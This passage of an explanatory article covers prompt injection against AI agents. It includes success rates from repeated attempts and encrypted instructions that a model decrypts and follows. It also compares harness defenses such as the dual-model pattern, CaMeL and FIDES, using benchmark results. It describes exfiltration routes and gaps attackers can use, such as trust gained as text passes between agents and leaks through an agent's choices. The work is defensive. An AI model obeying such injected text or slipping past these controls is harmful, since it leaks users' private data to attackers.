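Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is:

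1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who puts the injection in a web page gets another attempt, without further effort, each time someone asks a model to summarize the page. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on a 2025 model in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Presumably nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while other scenarios were easy to attack.

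The formula can therefore be too pessimistic about repeated attempts on one target. But uneven results make the average less useful. A 1% average could mean that attacks succeed once in 100 attempts in every scenario, or every time in one scenario out of 100. An attacker who finds such a scenario needs only one attempt.

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still succeed eventually in many scenarios. In Anthropic's coding tests with safeguards on, the original Shade succeeded in only 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Success rates also vary so much by task that an average across tasks can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker succeeded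 on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Checking text again after decryption

The Cloud Security Alliance proposes that filters check text again after any decoding or decryption. In the Grok demonstration, a filter at that point would have received the attacker's instructions in readable form before the model did.

The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on a list of ciphers. However a program transforms a web page, the model can follow the resulting instructions only once they enter its context, so a filter at that point covers every such transformation. Strong encryption even helps the defender, because the plaintext has to appear in the sandbox's output. If the model decodes a simple cipher itself, there is no separate output to check.

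Many of Anthropic's products already have filters, called prompt injection probes, that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of 80%. Against Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, a reduction of 19%. If the probes and the models had failed independently, the probes should have blocked a similar share of the successful attacks on each model. Apparently the probes also missed most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5, so they added less protection for that model.

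Every check also slows the agent, which has to wait for the verdict. If a check takes 0.2 seconds, a web summary with two tool calls takes 0.4 seconds longer, which few users would notice, but a coding task with 300 tool calls takes an extra minute.

False alarms accumulate just as successful attacks do. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tool results, a task with 30 of them has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995³⁰). Reducing that chance to 1% would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one in 3,000 harmless results. Filter designers can usually reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it then misses more attacks. They could also have it check only the results that derive from outside content, if the harness tracks which ones those are.

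The filter needs access to intermediate results because the evidence may not exist anywhere else. The web page contains only ciphertext, and the final reply may be an ordinary summary. Only the harness's operator, which is xAI for Grok's web version, can put a filter between the sandbox and the model. A business could place its own filter between its employees and a chatbot, but that filter would receive only the questions and answers unless the chatbot's provider also passed on the result of every tool call.

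Even a well-placed filter has to recognize the decrypted text as an attack. This is the ordinary problem of detecting injections, with the limits that Ball and colleagues identified. Checking the text again after decryption removes the advantage that encryption gave the attacker, but the filter will still miss any instruction it would have missed in plaintext.

### Encrypted text as a warning sign

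A filter can also flag a page before anything runs if the page supplies both ciphertext and instructions for decrypting it. Adversa AI advises reviewing such pages but never blocking them, and gives no reason.

One good reason is that encrypted text has legitimate uses. Programmers sometimes keep encrypted passwords in a shared project, with a note on how authorized colleagues can unlock them. Technical standards include sample ciphertexts with their keys so that developers can check whether their software decrypts them correctly. Puzzle competitions publish encrypted messages to solve. A coding agent that refused to handle any of these would fail at ordinary work.

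The key is stronger evidence of an attack than the ciphertext. Encryption keeps nothing secret when the key is on the same page, so a page that includes both must have some other purpose. The surrounding text makes that purpose clear in a lesson or a technical standard, but an article about heating bills has no obvious reason to include a key or ciphertext.

If attacks are rare enough, even a warning sign that seldom appears on harmless pages will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an attack, and the sign appears on 90% of those pages and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million pages, it would flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless pages, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct. These figures are invented, but most flags will be wrong whenever the sign appears on more harmless pages than there are pages with attacks.

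Adversa's "never" may still be too strict for a chat assistant. Someone who asks for a summary of an article rarely needs the encrypted part, so the assistant could skip it, summarize the rest and say what it skipped. In the example, about 1,000 users would get a slightly incomplete summary and 90 would avoid a possible leak, which seems a good trade. With a coding agent, the skipped material could be what the user needs. Blocking also helps attackers find the rule's limits, because they can keep changing a page until it gets through. They learn less from a silent review.

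The review can be automated, and at the scale of a popular assistant it usually has to be. When the page supplies the key, the harness can decrypt the text in isolation and have a filter read the result before the main model does. This adds little overhead and settles many cases. For the rest, the assistant can ask the user whether they expected encrypted material on the page.

Adversa AI also recommends looking for suspicious sequences of actions rather than a single suspicious text. In one of its examples, untrusted content enters the context, the agent runs code, and the agent then contacts a computer that has nothing to do with its task. Summarizing the article about heating bills could involve the first two steps, if the agent averages the prices in a table, but not the third. A monitor can detect the sequence without understanding the attacker's words, so encryption doesn't hide it.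 But an alert that arrives after the agent has contacted the attacker's server is too late to prevent a leak, so the harness has to hold the request until the check is complete.

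## Can the software around the model limit the damage?

The harness can prevent a theft even after an attacker has fooled the model, because the model only requests actions and the harness carries them out. It can block connections to outside addresses without analyzing any text, so encrypting the text doesn't help the attacker. But some useful tasks also fail or need the user's approval.

### Adversa's advice to defenders

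Adversa AI recommends that agents read untrusted content in a separate context with no tools and no credentials. That context should return only structured data, such as a list of prices, to the part of the agent that can act. A malicious page could still supply a false price, but it couldn't get the agent to send an email.

The harness should also hold outbound and irreversible actions until the user approves them. These include contacting a new internet address, publishing code and writing files outside the agent's workspace. Adversa wants the approval box to show the actual data the agent would send, because the user can't judge a request from a placeholder. If nobody is there to approve, for example when the agent runs overnight, the harness should refuse the action.

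An investigator can use a full record of tool calls to see what the agent had read before it acted. The same record supplies the data for the alerts Adversa recommends on suspicious sequences of calls. It will also contain private data, so the operator has to limit who can read it.

Adversa suggests that buyers ask vendors whether their product separates tool output from instructions, and whether it can refuse a tool call whose inputs came from fetched content. The second question is more revealing, because a vendor whose product uses role tags could answer yes to the first even though a model may ignore those tags. Refusing a call requires a control outside the model.

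Adversa's own platform lowers an agent's trust level once the agent touches untrusted content. Adversa claims this stops the attack, but only its own word supports that. The general approach has better support, because researchers have published and tested several similar designs.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. For "summarize this page", the process would be:

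1. The privileged model requests the page. The controller fetches it, stores the text as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

Encrypted instructions on the page would stay inside VAR1, because the quarantined model can't run a program to decrypt them. Even readable instructions could change only the summary. The design's one exception to the separation is that the quarantined model may pass on a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the choice is on the list.

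Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the design, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's email address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has added instructions to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

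### CaMeL: plan first, then read

DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. For Bob's document, the program would read the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. The notes can supply values for these steps but can't add a step.

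A custom interpreter runs the program and uses tags called capabilities to track where each value came from and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the document, it checks the recipient against the user's policy. If the address came from the notes and the policy doesn't already list it, the system treats it as untrusted and asks the user before sending anything there.

CaMeL checks its policies as each tool call comes up. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, adds checks on the plan before it runs.

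A fixed plan can still contain branches, such as what to do if a search finds nothing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and finds that a fake button can steer the agent into the wrong branch. The attacker can choose only among actions the plan allows, which is much safer than being able to add new ones through a web page. But a plan with more branches gives the attacker more actions to choose from.

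### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read it.

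Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who would like to know them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. A reply based on both therefore has only one permitted reader:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

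The harness won't send that reply to Marco without Alex's approval.

Under these rules, one untrusted email could restrict everything the agent does afterwards. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. The main model can open a variable if the task requires it, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted.

It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, too little to contain an attacker's instructions. A developer may therefore let the agent act on such an answer, although an attacker could still make the answer wrong.

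### Applying labels to "summarize this page"

Suppose someone discusses their health with a chat agent, then asks it to summarize the article about heating bills. The harness labels the chat trusted and private, and the article untrusted and public. Once untrusted content has influenced the agent's plan, the harness blocks any outbound request that carries private data.

| Event | Label on the data | What the harness does |
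|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | Trusted, private | Opens the page the user named |
| The article enters the context | Untrusted, public | Marks the whole context untrusted and private |
| The agent runs a program on the article | Untrusted, private | Adds the output without raising its trust |
| The model requests an outside address containing the chat | Untrusted, private | Blocks the request or asks the user |
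| The model writes the summary | Untrusted, private | Shows it to the user, who may read it |

If *R* is the set of people who would receive the data and *S* is the set who may read it, the harness allows an outbound request when:

the context is trusted, or *R* ⊆ *S*

Opening the article meets the first condition, because only the user's request has influenced the agent so far. Sending the chat to an attacker's server meets neither, because the context is untrusted by then and the attacker isn't allowed to read the chat.

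The table would be the same if the attacker had written the instructions in plaintext. The program in the third row could average prices or decrypt a message, and its output would get the same label because the input came from the same page. Labels carried through the sandbox preserve the provenance that was lost in the Grok attack, so the harness doesn't have to recognize the decrypted text as hostile.

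The rule works only if it covers every way data can leave. A program in the sandbox mustn't be able to contact the internet directly. The rule must also cover links and images in the reply, because displaying an image can send data to the server that hosts it. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so the rule applies to them too.

The rule would also block some harmless requests. If the article continued on a second page, the agent couldn't open that page without approval, because the model would have chosen the address in an untrusted and private context. Hiding the article in a variable would help with later requests, because the main model's context would stay trusted.

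### What the AgentDojo results show

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Testers hide an attacker's instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, then measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the types of attack that CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so the model would cost nearly three times as much to run.

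Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, they found none. But the rules also prevented many ordinary tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
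| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% without rules to 50% with FIDES. An ordinary agent with the same rules averaged 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. In the travel setting, the variables made results worse because GPT-4o often used them badly. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

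A better model can't recover everything. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow what it says, for example by scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the payment. They are meant to do this, since an attacker could have written the file, but they also stop the user from paying a genuine bill.

One task succeeded when it should have been blocked. The agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from its size alone and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. This broke no rule, but the rules could not check whether the agent had judged the transaction correctly.

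### Do the results carry over to harder tasks and attacks?

AgentDojo favors designs that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built 60 harder tasks, averaging about seven steps, in which the agent must follow helpful outside instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL's completion rate dropped severely on these tasks. They are closer to what people want from an agent, so CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo overstates how useful it would be in open-ended work.

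CaMeL seems to lower task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark of industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. Completion rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by a smaller but still substantial 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The team also found a gap in CaMeL's protection. Suppose one agent reads a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator can paste text from the database into its request to the third agent, and the third agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. The text becomes trusted by passing between agents, much as Adversa says it does by passing through a sandbox.

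To close the gap, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with separate channels. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. This fixed set of attacks has become too easy for the strongest models to resist, so it can't show how much a defence adds for them.

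Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with fixed attacks overstated how well many defences work, though some defences that restrict what an agent can do also held up against adaptive attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues at a security company tested an adaptive attack on Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call for each task. Progent had reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the team used a small model and only one handwritten style of attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

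Fixed rules will probably last longer than filters, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until a filter accepts it, but rewording doesn't change the label a rule checks. To get past a rule, the attacker has to find a mislabelled source, a route the rule doesn't cover, or a user who will approve the request.

### Approval fatigue

The usual way to handle a blocked action is to ask the user, but Willison expects people to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

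Labels can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. One that used labels and asked only when an action broke a rule needed about 32, and FIDES needed about 19.

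These researchers, most of them at Microsoft, argue that such designs are usually compared unfairly. The protected agent is not allowed to ask the user for help, while the unprotected agent acts as if the user had approved everything. When neither could ask, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the ordinary agent completed 24%. The argument is convincing for coding agents, which often ask before acting. It is less convincing for a chat assistant like Grok, which sent the data without asking, so its users would notice only the new interruptions.

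The team's own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals and completed 73% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 76%. The team reports no successful attacks, but this result assumes that users reject every malicious request they see, which is optimistic given what the team writes about fatigue.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. This is reasonable for a short list the user has read, but it would be dangerous for a page containing ciphertext, because the user would be vouching for instructions they can't read, and the decrypted text would then count as trusted.

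Clearer approval boxes would also help. Raw data can be unreadable, so a message like "part of this chat, to a site you haven't used before" may be more useful than the full address. Labels make such a message possible because the harness then has a record of where the data came from and who would receive it.

### Deployment and engineering effort

These designs have begun to reach products for developers. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. If a malicious report gets the agent to read a file of secrets, the harness allows the read but blocks the agent from posting the contents publicly. The system also records the labels and the decision for each tool call,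 which gives investigators the kind of evidence Adversa recommends keeping.

Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental support into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text terminal. The support covers only some tools so far.

Someone has to decide which material to label as trusted. GitHub's server labels material from private repositories as trusted and material from public ones as untrusted. This is a practical starting point, but a private repository can contain a customer's message or code copied from a stranger. If an attacker wrote that text, it would be labeled as trusted, and every later check would rely on that label.

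The protection can also fail if a developer forgets to label a tool, because Agent Framework treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. In the heating bill example, if the browsing tool were unlabelled, the context would stay trusted and the harness would allow the leak. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would be safer but would block more harmless actions until developers had labelled all their tools.

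The work grows with the number of tools. To connect a new server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy. CaMeL takes more work because developers have to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Progent is easier to adopt because it can work with an existing agent, but it doesn't track where the data in a request came from.

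Removing a capability may be simpler for a small product. An assistant that only summarizes pages has little need to open addresses that the model composes. Labels are more useful when an agent needs every part of the lethal trifecta, because they restrict the combination without removing any one ability.

### Harms these designs don't prevent

A malicious page can still corrupt its own summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A page about heating bills could similarly make the model recommend a fraudulent supplier in its summary. The agent takes no forbidden action, but the user may lose money by believing the summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly leave such attacks out of scope.

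Some information can also leak through the agent's choices. If an agent opens one web page when a chat mentions an illness and another when it doesn't, anyone who can see which page it opened can tell whether the chat mentioned the illness, even though neither address contains any text from the chat. That can be enough to reveal a diagnosis, though an attacker would learn much less this way than from a full copy of the conversation. FIDES doesn't guarantee protection against this kind of leak, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of a related kind in their own system.

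All these designs treat what the user types as trusted. If someone persuades a user to paste in malicious text, that text gets the same label as the user's own request.

For the same reason, they don't prevent jailbreaks, which Kolluri and colleagues exclude from their aims. In Adversa's Gemini demonstration, the encrypted text arrived in the user's own message, so a harness using these labels would have marked it as trusted.
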